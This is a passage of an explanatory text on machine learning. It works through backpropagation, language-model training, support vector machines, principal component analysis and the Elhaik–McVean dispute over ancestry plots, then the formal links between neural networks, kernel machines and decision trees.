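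He also suspected, wrongly, that a network without loops would need about as many layers as the image has points to recognise connectedness, though he said he had no proof. One group of layers can work out which points are joined by paths of up to two steps, the next group extends this to four steps, and so on. Fourteen doublings are enough for 10,000 points, although the network needs an enormous number of units.

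### Passing the error backwards

Choosing hidden units by hand is easy for exclusive-or but impractical for photographs. The perceptron rule can't choose them because it requires the correct output of each unit it adjusts, and the training data give correct outputs only for the last layer. Because each unit applies a threshold, a small change in a hidden unit's weights also usually leaves its output exactly the same, so there is no way to tell from the output which direction to move the weights in.

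Backpropagation removes the second problem by replacing the threshold with a smooth function. The usual choice in the 1980s was the sigmoid, σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + *e*⁻ᶻ), which rises gradually from 0 to 1 and has a slope of σ(*z*)(1 − σ(*z*)). A unit's activation is the number it produces for a given input.

The smallest network with a hidden unit is a chain. The input *x* feeds a hidden unit with activation *h* = σ(*w*₁*x*), which feeds an output unit with activation *y* = σ(*w*₂*h*). If the target is *t*, the error is *E* = ½(*y* − *t*)². The chain rule of calculus says that the effect of a weight on the error is the product of the effects along the path between them:

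∂*E*/∂*w*₂ = (*y* − *t*) × *y*(1 − *y*) × *h*

∂*E*/∂*w*₁ = (*y* − *t*) × *y*(1 − *y*) × *w*₂ × *h*(1 − *h*) × *x*

The first two factors are the same in both lines, so the program calculates them once, at the output, and passes the result back through *w*₂ to the hidden unit. This backward step gives backpropagation its name.

Take an input of 1, a target of 1 and both weights equal to 0.5, with no bias. One step of training then goes as follows:

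1. Forward: *h* = σ(0.5) = 0.622 and *y* = σ(0.311) = 0.577, so the error is 0.089.
2. Backward, at the output: (0.577 − 1) × 0.577 × 0.423 = −0.103. Multiplying by *h* gives a gradient of −0.064 for *w*₂.
3. Backward, at the hidden unit: −0.103 × 0.5 × 0.622 × 0.378 × 1 gives a gradient of −0.012 for *w*₁.
4. Update: subtract each gradient, multiplied by a step size, from its weight. With a step size of 1, *w*₂ becomes 0.564 and *w*₁ becomes 0.512.

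The output is now 0.587 and the error 0.085. Training repeats this over many examples and many passes, a procedure known as gradient descent.

In a wider network, a hidden unit affects the error through every unit it feeds, so the program adds up the signals coming back from all of them. If δₖ is the signal at unit *k* in the next layer and *w*ₖⱼ is the weight from unit *j* to unit *k*, then

δⱼ = *h*ⱼ(1 − *h*ⱼ) × Σₖ *w*ₖⱼδₖ

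and the gradient for any weight leading into unit *j* is δⱼ times the activation at the other end of that connection. One forward and one backward pass give the gradients for all the weights. Nudging each weight separately to see what happens would take a million forward passes for a million weights.

The first gradient in the example is only about a fifth of the second, and this shrinking becomes a problem in deep networks. The slope of a sigmoid is never more than 1/4, so with weights of 0.5 the signal shrinks at least eightfold at each layer, and more than a billionfold over ten layers. Modern networks mostly avoid sigmoids between layers. A common alternative outputs *z* when *z* is positive and 0 otherwise, so its slope is 1 wherever the unit is active. Many networks also have connections that carry the signal past several layers unchanged.

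### What training loses and gains

Unlike the perceptron rule, backpropagation is not guaranteed to find weights that classify every example correctly, even if such weights exist. The perceptron can learn with all its weights starting at zero, but a network with two sigmoid hidden units cannot learn exclusive-or that way. It outputs 0.5 for all four cases. The errors cancel, every gradient is zero, and the weights never change. Equal nonzero starting weights are also a problem, because hidden units that start identical receive identical corrections and stay identical. Programmers therefore start with small random weights.

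In practice the lack of a guarantee has mattered less than critics expected. Shavlik and colleagues trained backpropagation networks on five data sets. On four of them they found no case of a network stuck in a local minimum, a point from which every small step makes the error worse. They often saw accuracy stay constant for a long time before rising again. On the fifth and largest data set, a text-to-speech task, they could make only a few passes through the data, so they trained from five random starts and kept the network that did best on the training set. While accuracy is constant, however, an observer can't be sure whether the network has finished learning or is on a temporary plateau.

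Backpropagation lets a network learn its own features. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams made the method famous with *Learning Representations by Back-Propagating Errors*, a 1986 article in *Nature*, though others had derived it earlier. According to the article's abstract, the ability to create useful new features distinguishes backpropagation from the perceptron procedure. A perceptron can only weigh the features it receives, whether from a designer or from random wiring. Minsky and Papert accepted that this works when the features suit the task, as in Arthur Samuel's draughts-playing program, but they expected little from general-purpose features chosen with no task in mind. Backpropagation avoids this objection by fitting the features to the task during training.

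This gain has a drawback for safety, because nobody chooses or labels the features that a network learns in its hidden layers. By contrast, a bank that chooses income and age as features knows what its model measures, even if it disputes the weights.

### One concept over many units

A learned feature does not necessarily have its own unit. In a local representation, one unit stands for one concept. In a distributed representation, a concept is a pattern of activations across many units, and each unit takes part in many patterns. The exclusive-or network is a tiny example. It represents "exactly one" as the pattern in which the first hidden unit is on and the second is off, and the first unit is also on when both features are present.

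Distributed representations can encode many concepts with few units. Twenty on-off units can represent only 20 concepts if each concept has its own unit, but they have over a million possible patterns. Similar concepts can also have similar patterns, so what a network learns about one carries over to the others. On the text-to-speech task, Shavlik and colleagues compared a local output code, which has one unit for each category of sound, with a distributed code based on the properties that define the sounds. Backpropagation benefited more from the distributed code than the tree-learner ID3 did.

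Minsky and Papert were suspicious of the idea that a machine's knowledge is spread throughout its network. They wrote of a "mystique" around such machines, and suspected that where perceptrons did succeed, a relatively small part of the network was responsible. Researchers now study whether that is true of a given network by examining its internals. To the extent that a representation is distributed, though, one unit reveals little of the information the network stores, and changing one weight to correct one piece of that information may alter others. Rosenblatt's connectionist view of memory had already ruled out a simple code for reading the contents of a system's memory.

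### From small networks to language models

Today's language models learn by the same procedure. The text is first cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each token becomes a list of numbers that the model also learns. Many layers then transform these lists. Most current models are transformers, in which some layers, called attention layers, combine information from different positions in the text. The last layer gives every token in the vocabulary a score, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1.

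Suppose a model reads "the cat sat on the" and has only three candidates for the next token: "mat" at 0.5, "floor" at 0.3 and "moon" at 0.2. The text continues with "floor". The loss, the usual measure of error, is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct token, here −ln 0.3 = 1.20. The gradient for each score is the model's probability minus the target, which is 1 for the correct token and 0 for the rest, so the gradients are +0.5 for "mat", −0.7 for "floor" and +0.2 for "moon". Gradient descent moves against the gradient, so the score for "floor" should rise and the other two should fall. Backpropagation carries these three numbers back through all the layers, just as it carried −0.103 through the two-unit chain, and every weight changes slightly.

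Pretraining repeats this over a vast collection of text. Rothschild argues that the result is more surprising than the mechanism, since predicting the next token at scale produces systems that can translate, summarise and hold a conversation. He also distinguishes the slow learning during training from the fast processing during use. A trained model's weights ordinarily stay fixed while it answers questions, even when it works through a long chain of reasoning.

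A pretrained model continues text in whatever way its training data make likely, which may mean answering a question, adding more questions or repeating a popular mistake. Developers therefore usually train it further on examples of good answers, with the same loss, and then apply reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to a prompt, and a scorer rates them. The scorer may be a second network trained to predict which answers people prefer, or a program that checks a mathematical result or runs a piece of code. In a simple version, the change in the weights for each answer is proportional to

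(score − average score) × gradient of log(probability of the answer)

If one of four answers is correct and scores 1 while the others score 0, the average score is 0.25. Subtracting this average from each score gives a factor of 0.75 for the correct answer, which training makes more likely, and −0.25 for each of the others, which training makes less likely. Backpropagation again computes the gradient.

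A single score for a long answer doesn't show which steps helped. Rothschild describes the same problem in chess, where a program learns whether it has won only when the game ends. He gives temporal-difference learning as an example of a solution. The program learns to predict how promising each position is, using its own later predictions as targets for earlier ones. This turns the final result into feedback on every move. Some methods for language models similarly estimate the value of a partly written answer, while others give every token the same credit.

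In pretraining, the target is always existing text. Reinforcement learning can reward an answer that nobody has written before, if the scorer rates it highly, so a model can become better at a task than the examples it learned from. Reinforcement learning makes any high-scoring answer more likely, including a wrong answer that was scored as right.

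## How do support vector machines and principal component analysis work?

The boundary that a perceptron or a backpropagation network learns depends partly on chance during training. A support vector machine (SVM) is less arbitrary because the criterion for the best boundary is fixed before the search begins. In 1992, Vladimir Vapnik and colleagues at Bell Labs published a version with kernels, which allow curved boundaries. In 1995 they completed the modern form by adding the soft margin, which tolerates some errors in the training set.

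### The widest margin

As with the perceptron, the score of an example *x* is *w*·*x* + *b*, and the label *y* is +1 or −1. The distance from a correctly classified example to the boundary is *y*(*w*·*x* + *b*)/|*w*|, and the margin is the smallest of these distances. Multiplying *w* and *b* by ten changes every score but leaves the line where it was, so the designer is free to fix the scale. The convention is that the nearest example has *y*(*w*·*x* + *b*) = 1. The margin is then 1/|*w*|, and making it as wide as possible means making *w* as short as possible:

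minimise ½|*w*|² subject to *yᵢ*(*w*·*xᵢ* + *b*) ≥ 1 for every example *i*

This is a convex problem with a single solution, so neither the order of the examples nor the starting point matters.

Among the six points from the first section, the closest examples of opposite classes are (3,3) and (1,1), which are 2.83 apart. Any separating line has to pass between them, so it can't be more than 1.41 from both. The solution, *w* = (0.5, 0.5) and *b* = −2, is the line *x*₁ + *x*₂ = 4, which reaches that limit. The perceptron's line, 2*x*₁ + *x*₂ = 5, is only 0.89 from (1,1).

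### Why only the support vectors count

To solve the problem, give each constraint a multiplier *αᵢ* ≥ 0, which acts as a price for breaking it, and form

*L* = ½|*w*|² − Σᵢ *αᵢ*[*yᵢ*(*w*·*xᵢ* + *b*) − 1]

At the solution the derivatives of *L* with respect to *w* and *b* are zero, which gives *w* = Σᵢ *αᵢyᵢxᵢ* and Σᵢ *αᵢyᵢ* = 0. Substituting these back into *L* removes *w* and *b* and leaves the dual problem, in which the multipliers are the only unknowns:

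maximise Σᵢ *αᵢ* − ½ Σᵢ Σⱼ *αᵢαⱼyᵢyⱼ*(*xᵢ*·*xⱼ*) subject to *αᵢ* ≥ 0 and Σᵢ *αᵢyᵢ* = 0

Only examples exactly at the margin can have a positive multiplier. These are the support vectors. All the others have a multiplier of zero and drop out of the sum for *w*.

The six points have two support vectors, (3,3) and (1,1). Their multipliers must share the same value, *a*, because Σᵢ *αᵢyᵢ* = 0. Then *w* = *a*(3,3) − *a*(1,1) = (2*a*, 2*a*), and the dual objective is 2*a* − 4*a*². It peaks at *a* = 1/4, which gives *w* = (0.5, 0.5) again. Deleting the other four examples, or moving (4,3) to (400,3), would not change the line.

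### The soft margin

An error in a support vector, however, can change the boundary. In the decision-tree example, correcting one measurement moved (1,1) to (3.2,1) and gave the tree a different root. With the same correction, the SVM's widest-margin line becomes *x*₂ = 2, so the boundary turns by 45 degrees and the distant point (5,0) flips from positive to negative, as it did in the tree. The line 3*x*₁ + 2*x*₂ = 13 would have kept (5,0) positive, but its margin is only 0.39, compared with 1 for *x*₂ = 2. If the example had instead landed among the positive ones, at (3.3,3.3) for instance, no line would separate the classes and the problem would have no solution.

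The soft margin lets each example break its constraint by an amount *ξᵢ*, at a price *C* per unit:

minimise ½|*w*|² + *C* Σᵢ *ξᵢ* subject to *yᵢ*(*w*·*xᵢ* + *b*) ≥ 1 − *ξᵢ* and *ξᵢ* ≥ 0

An example with *ξᵢ* between 0 and 1 is on the correct side of the boundary but inside the margin, and one with *ξᵢ* above 1 is on the wrong side. In the dual, the only change is that no multiplier may exceed *C*, which limits how much any one example can influence the boundary.

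With *C* = 1, the altered data still give the line *x*₂ = 2. With *C* = 0.1, the line is roughly 0.32*x*₁ + 0.37*x*₂ = 1.37, which leaves (3.2,1) just on the wrong side and makes (5,0) positive again. Whether that is an improvement depends on whether (3.2,1) was a recording error or a real but unusual case, and the mathematics doesn't distinguish the two. Practitioners usually choose *C* by cross-validation, which favours the value that works for most examples.

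### Kernels

The dual uses the examples only through their inner products, *xᵢ*·*xⱼ*. The finished classifier also uses them only through inner products, and gives a new point *x* the score Σᵢ *αᵢyᵢ*(*xᵢ*·*x*) + *b*. A programmer can therefore replace every inner product with a kernel, a function *K*(*x*, *z*) that equals an inner product in some other feature space, without computing the coordinates in that space.

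Take *K*(*x*, *z*) = (*x*·*z*)². With two features,

(*x*₁*z*₁ + *x*₂*z*₂)² = *x*₁²*z*₁² + 2*x*₁*x*₂*z*₁*z*₂ + *x*₂²*z*₂²

which is the ordinary inner product of (*x*₁², √2*x*₁*x*₂, *x*₂²) and (*z*₁², √2*z*₁*z*₂, *z*₂²). Squaring one number has done the work of a third feature, the product of the original two. That is enough for exclusive-or, which no single perceptron can compute. Solving the dual with this kernel gives multipliers of 6 for (0,0), 4 each for (0,1) and (1,0), and 2 for (1,1), with *b* = −1. The score simplifies to 2(*x*₁ − *x*₂)² − 1:

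| Input | New features | Score | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | (0, 0, 0) | −1 | negative |
| (0,1) | (0, 0, 1) | +1 | positive |
| (1,0) | (1, 0, 0) | +1 | positive |
| (1,1) | (1, √2, 1) | −1 | negative |

The boundary is flat in the new space. In the original plane it consists of two parallel lines, with the positive region outside them.

The kernel saves more computation at higher powers. With 100 features and a fifth power instead of a square, the new space has about 92 million dimensions, but each kernel value still takes about 100 multiplications. The popular Gaussian kernel, exp(−|*x* − *z*|²/2*σ*²), corresponds to a space with infinitely many dimensions. However, training may need the similarity of every pair of examples, which for 100,000 examples means a table of 10 billion entries. The finished model is a weighted list of training examples rather than a short formula. Someone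 also has to choose the kernel before training, whereas backpropagation fits the features to the task.

### What statistical learning theory promises

A classifier need not overfit even in a space with 92 million dimensions, and the theory that Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis began in the 1960s explains why. They measured the flexibility of a family of classifiers by what is now called its VC dimension, the largest number of points that the family can label in every possible way. Straight lines in a plane have a VC dimension of 3. If three points aren't in a row, some line can produce each of their eight possible labellings. For any four points, at least one labelling is impossible, such as exclusive-or for the corners of a square. With *d* features, flat boundaries have a VC dimension of *d* + 1.

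One standard form of their result covers a family with VC dimension *h* and *N* training examples. With probability at least 1 − *δ*, every classifier in the family satisfies

error on new cases ≤ training error + √[(*h*(ln(2*N*/*h*) + 1) + ln(4/*δ*))/*N*]

The added term is 0.06 for lines in a plane, with 10,000 examples and *δ* = 0.05. A classifier with no training errors would therefore have an error rate of at most 6% on new cases, with 95% confidence. But if the examples are 10,000 documents, each with 10,000 word-count features, then *h* is 10,001 and the added term is 1.30, which is useless because no error rate can exceed 1.

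This is where the margin comes in. If all the examples lie within a distance *R* of some central point, boundaries that keep a margin of at least *γ* have a VC dimension of at most about *R*²/*γ*² + 1, however many features there are. The same ratio, with the bias counted as a weight, limits the number of corrections a perceptron makes. If the documents are scaled so that *R* = 1 and the SVM achieves a margin of 0.1, *h* falls from 10,001 to 101 and the added term to 0.25. (Strictly, nobody knows the margin until training is over. Later proofs allow for this at the price of some extra terms.)

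A guarantee of "at most 25% errors" is still weak. Testing the classifier on another 10,000 documents would usually measure its error rate to within a percentage point. The bounds are more useful for explaining why wide margins help than for guaranteeing a particular model's accuracy.

They also depend on the assumption that the training examples and future cases are independent draws from the same distribution. Asai (2022), in *Dr. Neurosymbolic*, a memo that explains statistics to researchers in symbolic AI, traces this assumption to an imagined "ground truth" distribution from which data collectors draw a finite sample. He adds that Bayesian methods don't formally need independent samples, but that in practice both schools of statistics assume them. If a bank trains a model on applicants from boom years and uses it to lend in a recession, it breaks the assumption, and the bound no longer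 applies, however wide the margin. The bank can't detect this from the training data alone.

Asai advises researchers who only want to use machine learning to skip any method without a clear theoretical justification, since better-founded methods have tended to replace the others. His criterion is that the training objective should amount to making the observed data as probable as possible. Language model pretraining meets this criterion because it makes the training text more probable. But a sound objective doesn't imply that anyone can bound the model's errors in use, and large networks so far mostly lack useful guarantees. Nguyen points out that real data are too complex and noisy to fit the clean hypotheses that make the mathematics tractable, and that the regularities researchers have found in deep learning usually hold only in closely related settings.

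### Directions of greatest variance

Principal component analysis (PCA) replaces the features in a table of examples with a smaller number of new ones, called components. *Principal Component Analysis*, by Greenacre, Groenen and colleagues, defines the components as the few linear combinations of the original features that explain as much of their variance as possible.

Start by subtracting the mean of each feature. The six points have a mean of (2,2), so (4,3) becomes (2,1) and (1,1) becomes (−1,−1). Next, compute the covariance matrix *S*, which holds the variance of each feature on its diagonal and the covariance of each pair elsewhere. Both features here have a variance of 2, and their covariance is 5/3:

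*S* = [2, 5/3; 5/3, 2]

If *u* is a direction of length 1, the variance of the data along it is *u*ᵀ*Su*. Maximising this variance while holding the length of *u* at 1, again using a Lagrange multiplier, gives the condition *Su* = *λu*. The solutions are the eigenvectors of *S*, and the variance along each is its eigenvalue *λ*. So the first principal component is the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue, the second is the one with the next largest, at right angles to the first, and so on.

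For the six points, *S* maps (1,1) to (11/3, 11/3), so the diagonal direction is an eigenvector with an eigenvalue of 11/3. The other eigenvector is (1,−1), with an eigenvalue of 1/3. The total variance is 4, and the first component accounts for 11/12 of it.

Keeping only that component reduces each example to one number, its position along the diagonal. Converting that number back into two coordinates gives an approximation of the original example. The point (3,3) is recovered exactly, but (4,3) and (3,4) both become (3.5,3.5), each with a squared error of 0.5. Reconstruction error is the average of these squared errors. Four of the six points have an error of 0.5 and two have none, so the average is 1/3, which equals the eigenvalue of the discarded component. By Pythagoras's theorem, each point's squared distance from the mean is the sum of its squared distances along the component and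 at right angles to it. Since the total is fixed, maximising the variance kept is the same as minimising the error. McVean (2009), in *A Genealogical Interpretation of Principal Components Analysis*, makes the same point using singular value decomposition, the matrix method that most software uses, whose leading terms give the best approximation to the data as measured by squared error.

### How principal components mislead

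"Best" here depends on the units. If *x*₁ is a length in centimetres, converting it to millimetres raises its variance a hundredfold. The first component then rotates from the diagonal to within five degrees of the *x*₁ axis and accounts for 99.7% of the variance, although the objects have not changed. This would not affect a decision tree, because its thresholds would move with the units. The common remedy is to divide each feature by its standard deviation first, but this gives a feature that is mostly noise as much weight as any other. McVean notes that in genetic data it gives rare variants more influence, though it makes little practical difference.

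The sign of a component is arbitrary. If (1,1) is an eigenvector, then (−1,−1) is too, so two programs can produce mirror-image plots of the same data. When two components have equal variance, their directions are also arbitrary, since any rotation of the pair within their plane fits the data equally well.

The mistake with the worst consequences is to treat a component's variance as a measure of its importance. Suppose the task were to tell examples with *x*₁ greater than *x*₂ from those with *x*₁ less than *x*₂. All the relevant information would lie in the second component, which has only 1/12 of the variance, and keeping only the first would merge (4,3) and (3,4) into one point. A component can also have a large variance for an uninteresting reason. *Adjusting for principal components can induce collider bias in genome-wide association studies* gives examples from genetics, where components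 that researchers took to represent ancestry can instead reflect family relationships within the sample, faults in the measuring equipment, or a single unusual stretch of the genome. The same caution applies to the principal components of a neural network's activations.

### A dispute over maps of ancestry

The most heated argument about what such components mean is in population genetics, where the data table has a row for each person and a column for each of many thousands of single-letter DNA variants. Researchers plot every person on the first two components and read the clusters and gradients as evidence of ancestry. *A probabilistic approach to visualize the effect of missing data on PCA* describes PCA as the most widely used method for reducing data of this kind.

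Elhaik (2022), in *Principal Component Analyses (PCA)-based findings in population genetic studies are highly biased*, concluded that PCA is unsuitable for population genetics and that between 32,000 and 216,000 genetic studies need re-evaluation. He tested it on colours, where the truth is known. Red, Green, Blue and Black are the points (1,0,0), (0,1,0), (0,0,1) and (0,0,0), so Black is 1 away from each of the others. With equal samples of each colour, the first two components account for 88% of the variance and place Black 0.82 away from each of the others.

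Unequal sample sizes distort the plot far more. In one of Elhaik's scenarios there are 200 samples of Black, 10 each of Red and Green, and 5 of Blue, and a fictitious research group concludes that Black has a Blue origin. With so few Blue samples, the covariance matrix has little variance in the blue direction, so that direction becomes the third component and is left off the plot. Blue then appears only 0.07 from Black, while Red and Green stay about 1 away, even though only the sample sizes have changed.

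Elhaik got similar reversals with human data. When he used 5 Africans, 25 Europeans, 10 East Asians and 20 Oceanians, the East Asians appeared to be a mixture of the other three groups. When he used 10 Europeans and 15 East Asians instead, the Europeans fell on a line between Africans and East Asians. He also revisited an ancestry test that a future candidate in the 2020 US presidential primaries published in October 2018, but drew no conclusion about the candidate. By choosing the reference samples, he could make a Pakistani, an Iranian and two Russians with no reported Native American ancestry produce the patterns used in the test as evidence of it.

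*A Genealogical Interpretation* had shown 13 years earlier that sampling shapes these plots. In it, McVean proved that when two populations are compared, the larger sample lies closer to the centre of the plot. With 80 genomes from one population and 20 from the other, the second lies four times as far from the centre. In *Theoretical Formulation of Principal Components Analysis*, three equally related populations appear unevenly spaced because their samples differ in size. McVean also showed that PCA can't distinguish two histories, such as steady migration and a past split, if they give the same average time back to a common ancestor for each pair of genomes. PCA also produces a plot whether or not the data reveal any structure. In his simulations, 10 variants produced a separation unrelated to the two populations, while 1,000 were enough to recover them.

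McVean and Elhaik mainly disagree about how to correct the distortion caused by unequal sample sizes. McVean simulated nine populations on a grid, each exchanging migrants with its neighbours, and found that principal component analysis reproduced the grid when the samples were equal in size but distorted it when they were unequal. He recommended taking subsamples of more equal size. Elhaik rejects this because the simulated populations were symmetrical. He argues that real populations contribute unequally to the covariance matrix even when researchers sample them evenly.

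*Response to Elhaik (PMID 36038559)*, posted on GitHub by dshriner, replies directly by reworking the colour model. Its code separates changing the axes from dropping some of them, two steps that a PCA plot combines. Changing the axes preserves every distance, so with all three components Black is still exactly 1 from each colour, whatever the sample sizes. The distortion comes entirely from the dropped component. This doesn't make conclusions drawn from a two-dimensional plot sound, but a researcher can check for the distortion by looking at further components.

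Two months before Elhaik's article, Peter's *A geometric relationship of F2, F3 and F4-statistics with principal component analysis* (2022) had offered evidence in favour of the plots. It compared them with *F*-statistics, a separate family of measures that geneticists use to test for mixture between populations. In a western Eurasian data set and a global one, the first few components approximated most of these statistics. Peter also proved that any population an *F*₃-statistic identifies as a mixture of two others must lie inside a particular circle on the plot. But a population inside the circle is not necessarily a mixture, because the plot may omit the dimension that sets it apart, as happened when Blue fell on top of Black.

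Others have partly supported Elhaik. William Amos of the University of Cambridge, quoted by Technology Networks, said that researchers who can run PCA several times will always be tempted to pick the output that "makes the best story". *Typological thinking in human genomics research* attributes the neat continental clusters in well-known plots partly to sampling, since the underlying collections over-represented isolated groups and included few African populations. Data from New York City residents showed a continuum instead.

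Elhaik's experiments make a strong case against inferring a population's history from the position of its dots, but they give much weaker support to his larger claim. He estimates that 32,000 to 216,000 papers used these plots, but he did not show that their conclusions depended on them. Some of his reversals rely on samples as small as five people. One of his own tests favours PCA, since the main structure of the colour data survived when he added as many random variants as real ones, and vanished only with ten times as many. He recommends instead tools he helped to develop, which compare each person with a fixed set of reference populations. With these tools, adding more people to the study doesn't change anyone's result, but researchers still have to choose the references.

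## How firm are the borders between the three paradigms?

A network with a single linear unit can carry out PCA, a statistical method, without anyone computing a covariance matrix. Mathematicians have found similar connections between every pair of paradigms, but each depends on conditions that often exclude the systems people most want to understand.

### Networks that find principal components

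In 1982 the Finnish computer scientist Erkki Oja studied a unit that outputs *y* = *w*·*x* and changes its weights after each example by a small step *η*:

*w* ← *w* + *ηy*(*x* − *yw*)

The term *yx* strengthens the weights of features that vary with the output. Alone, it would make the weights grow forever, but the term −*y*²*w* keeps their length close to 1. The average change in *w* over the data is *η*[*Sw* − (*w*ᵀ*Sw*)*w*], where *S* is the covariance matrix. Apart from *w* = 0, this change is zero only when *w* is an eigenvector of *S* with length 1, and only the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue is stable.

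For the six points from the first section, with their mean subtracted, the weights start at *w* = (1, 0) and the step is 0.1. The average change moves the weights to (1, 0.17) and then to (0.97, 0.32), toward the diagonal direction (0.71, 0.71), which is the first principal component. Convergence to this component requires centred data, steps that shrink over time and a single direction of greatest variance.

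An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its input after passing it through a smaller hidden layer. In 1989 Pierre Baldi and Kurt Hornik proved that if all the units are linear and training minimizes squared error, there are no local minima in which training could get stuck. The best weights give the same reconstruction as PCA with the same number of components. With one hidden unit, for example, the network turns (4,3) into (3.5,3.5), as PCA did.

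However, the autoencoder finds only the space that the principal components span, not the components themselves. One hidden unit might output the sum of the first two components and another their difference, with no effect on the reconstruction, so it would be wrong to interpret each hidden unit as a principal component. The proof also fails for non-linear hidden units, which most useful autoencoders have.

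### Gradient descent and the widest margin

Unlike the perceptron rule, gradient descent on the logarithmic loss that language models use keeps changing a sigmoid unit's weights after the unit has separated the classes. Larger weights make each answer more confident and reduce the loss, so training never reaches a minimum. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues prove in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2017) that although the weights grow without limit, their direction converges to that of the widest-margin boundary that an SVM finds.

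This happens because an example's influence on the weights falls roughly exponentially as its score rises. The point (3,3) is 1.41 from the line *x*₁ + *x*₂ = 4, and (4,3) is 2.12 from it. When the feature weights have a length of 1, the nearer point has about twice as much influence. At a length of 10, it has more than a thousand times as much. Eventually only the nearest examples, the support vectors, matter. Training therefore maximises the margin, even though the loss doesn't include one. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) compares this to linear regression, where gradient descent also selects one particular solution from infinitely many that fit the training data perfectly.

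The theorem treats the bias as the weight of an extra feature, which can give a slightly different line from an ordinary SVM's, though both give *x*₁ + *x*₂ = 4 for the six points. It also requires separable classes and small enough steps. Convergence is extremely slow. According to *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2018), the distance from the final direction shrinks in proportion to 1/log *t* after *t* steps, so going from a thousand steps to a million only halves it. Someone who stops training after a normal number of steps may therefore have a line noticeably different from the final one.

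The result partly extends to deep networks. *Position* (2026), a paper on research methods, cites work by Lyu and Li on networks in which multiplying every weight by a constant multiplies the output by a fixed power of that constant. On standard image sets, these networks' margin, adjusted for the size of the weights, kept growing after they stopped making training errors. But the proof for deep networks guarantees only that training leads toward a point where no small change of direction would widen the margin to first order, and a wider margin may exist elsewhere.

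### Very wide networks as kernel machines

Arthur Jacot, Franck Gabriel and Clément Hongler found a closer link to kernels in 2018. For any network *f* with weights *θ*, they defined the neural tangent kernel:

*K*(*x*, *z*) = ∇*f*(*x*)·∇*f*(*z*)

where ∇*f*(*x*) lists how much the output for *x* would change for a small change in each weight. Two examples are similar, in this sense, if training on one also changes the output for the other. The two-unit chain from the section on backpropagation had an output of 0.577 for an input of 1, with a target of 1. Its kernel value for that input with itself is 0.0239. Multiplying this by the error of 0.423 predicts that a training step of size 1 will raise the output by 0.010, which is what happened.

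In a small network the kernel changes as the weights do, but in a very wide one it hardly changes, because many units contribute to the output and each weight can move less. With a million hidden units, each weight needs to move only about a thousandth as far as it would with a single hidden unit. In the limit of infinite width, the kernel stays fixed at the value set by the random starting weights. Training with squared error and very small steps is then equivalent to kernel regression, which, like an SVM, predicts from a weighted sum of similarities to the training examples.

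But the equivalence depends on ∇*f* barely changing during training. The features in the hidden layers then barely change either, so backpropagation can't fit them to the task, and the network learns little about how to represent its inputs. Networks used in practice, including language models, usually change their features a great deal, so this theorem doesn't justify applying a guarantee for kernel machines to a chatbot.

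### A network as a decision tree

The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, is the common alternative to the sigmoid, and its slope is either 0 (off) or 1 (on). As long as the same units stay on, the whole network is a linear function. *Neural Networks are Decision Trees* (Aytekin, 2022) uses this to rewrite a network as a tree. Each test checks whether one unit is on, and each leaf contains the linear function for the resulting pattern of on and off units.

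A ReLU version of the exclusive-or network shows how. Its first hidden unit computes *x*₁ + *x*₂, its second computes *x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1, and the output is the first activation minus twice the second. A tree of two tests reproduces it:

| Value of *x*₁ + *x*₂ | First unit | Second unit | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or less | off | off | 0 |
| above 0, up to 1 | on | off | *x*₁ + *x*₂ |
| above 1 | on | on | 2 − *x*₁ − *x*₂ |

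The fourth pattern, with only the second unit on, is impossible, so the tree can omit it.

Aytekin did the same with a network trained to compute *x*² for inputs between −2.5 and 2.5. Its four hidden units gave a tree with 16 leaves, and removing impossible branches left five. The smaller tree makes faults in the network easier to see. The pieces are not symmetrical around zero, although *x*² is, and the network uses the formula 3.47*x* − 2.83 for every input above 1, so it would output about 32 instead of 100 for an input of 10.

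*Unwrapping All ReLU Networks* (2023) proves the equivalence for every feedforward ReLU network and every input. With smooth units such as sigmoids, Aytekin's tree would need infinitely many branches. The result also doesn't directly cover transformers, because attention layers multiply activations together and so aren't linear even when the pattern of active units is fixed.

Even where the conversion is exact, the tree is usually far too large to read. Aytekin notes that 64 units in the first layer alone give 2⁶⁴ branches, about 18 quintillion. That figure is too high when there are few features. With two features, 64 units define 64 lines, which divide the plane into at most 2,081 regions. With 64 or more features, as in almost any photograph, all 2⁶⁴ patterns can occur. *Oblique Decision Trees from Derivatives of ReLU Networks* (Lee and Jaakkola, 2019) presents the same fact as an advantage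 of networks, since *M* units can replace a tree with 2ᴹ leaves.

In *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees*, Monke, Fresz and colleagues (2025) avoid this explosion by building only the branches that training examples reach. They estimate that converting a network with 10,000 hidden units would take between 3 and 30 minutes and up to 630 gigabytes of memory, while an earlier exact method would need about 6 × 10⁴⁹ years. However, a new input may produce a pattern that isn't in the tree. Until someone adds a branch for it, the tree doesn't show how the network behaves on such inputs, which are often the ones a safety auditor cares about. Each test in the tree also combines many features, whereas ID3 tests one at a time. Monke and colleagues concede that without further simplification the tree's interpretability "remains theoretical in nature". Fitting a small tree that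 only approximates the network is a separate technique.

### Where trees and networks come apart

Converting a decision tree into a neural network is easy if the designer can choose the units. *Programming by Rewards* (2020) shows that a three-layer network can encode any tree exactly. The first layer performs the tests, the second has a unit for each path to a leaf, and the third outputs the answer. This requires units with sharp thresholds, which gradient descent can't train directly.

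A ReLU network needs a large total weight to produce a sharp boundary. To approximate the test "*x*₁ greater than 2", its output can rise from 0 to 1 over a short interval of width *ε*. The slope goes from 0 to 1/*ε* and back to 0, a total change of 2/*ε*. That is 20 for an interval of 0.1, 2,000 for 0.001 and infinite for a true step. Kumar (2026), in *A Gap Between Decision Trees and Neural Networks*, studies Radon total variation, which generalises this quantity to many features. It measures the smallest total weight that a network with one hidden layer, however wide, needs to compute a function.

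In January 2026, Kumar published a proof that the Radon total variation is infinite for a tree that outputs 1 inside a box-shaped region and 0 outside. A network with one hidden layer and a fixed limit on this quantity therefore can't approximate the tree's output arbitrarily closely. It needs more layers or ever larger weights. If the tree's tests involve two or more features, replacing each step with a ramp or a sigmoid generally still gives an infinite value. Blurring the whole tree with a Gaussian makes the value finite, but Kumar's upper bound on it grows exponentially with the number of features.

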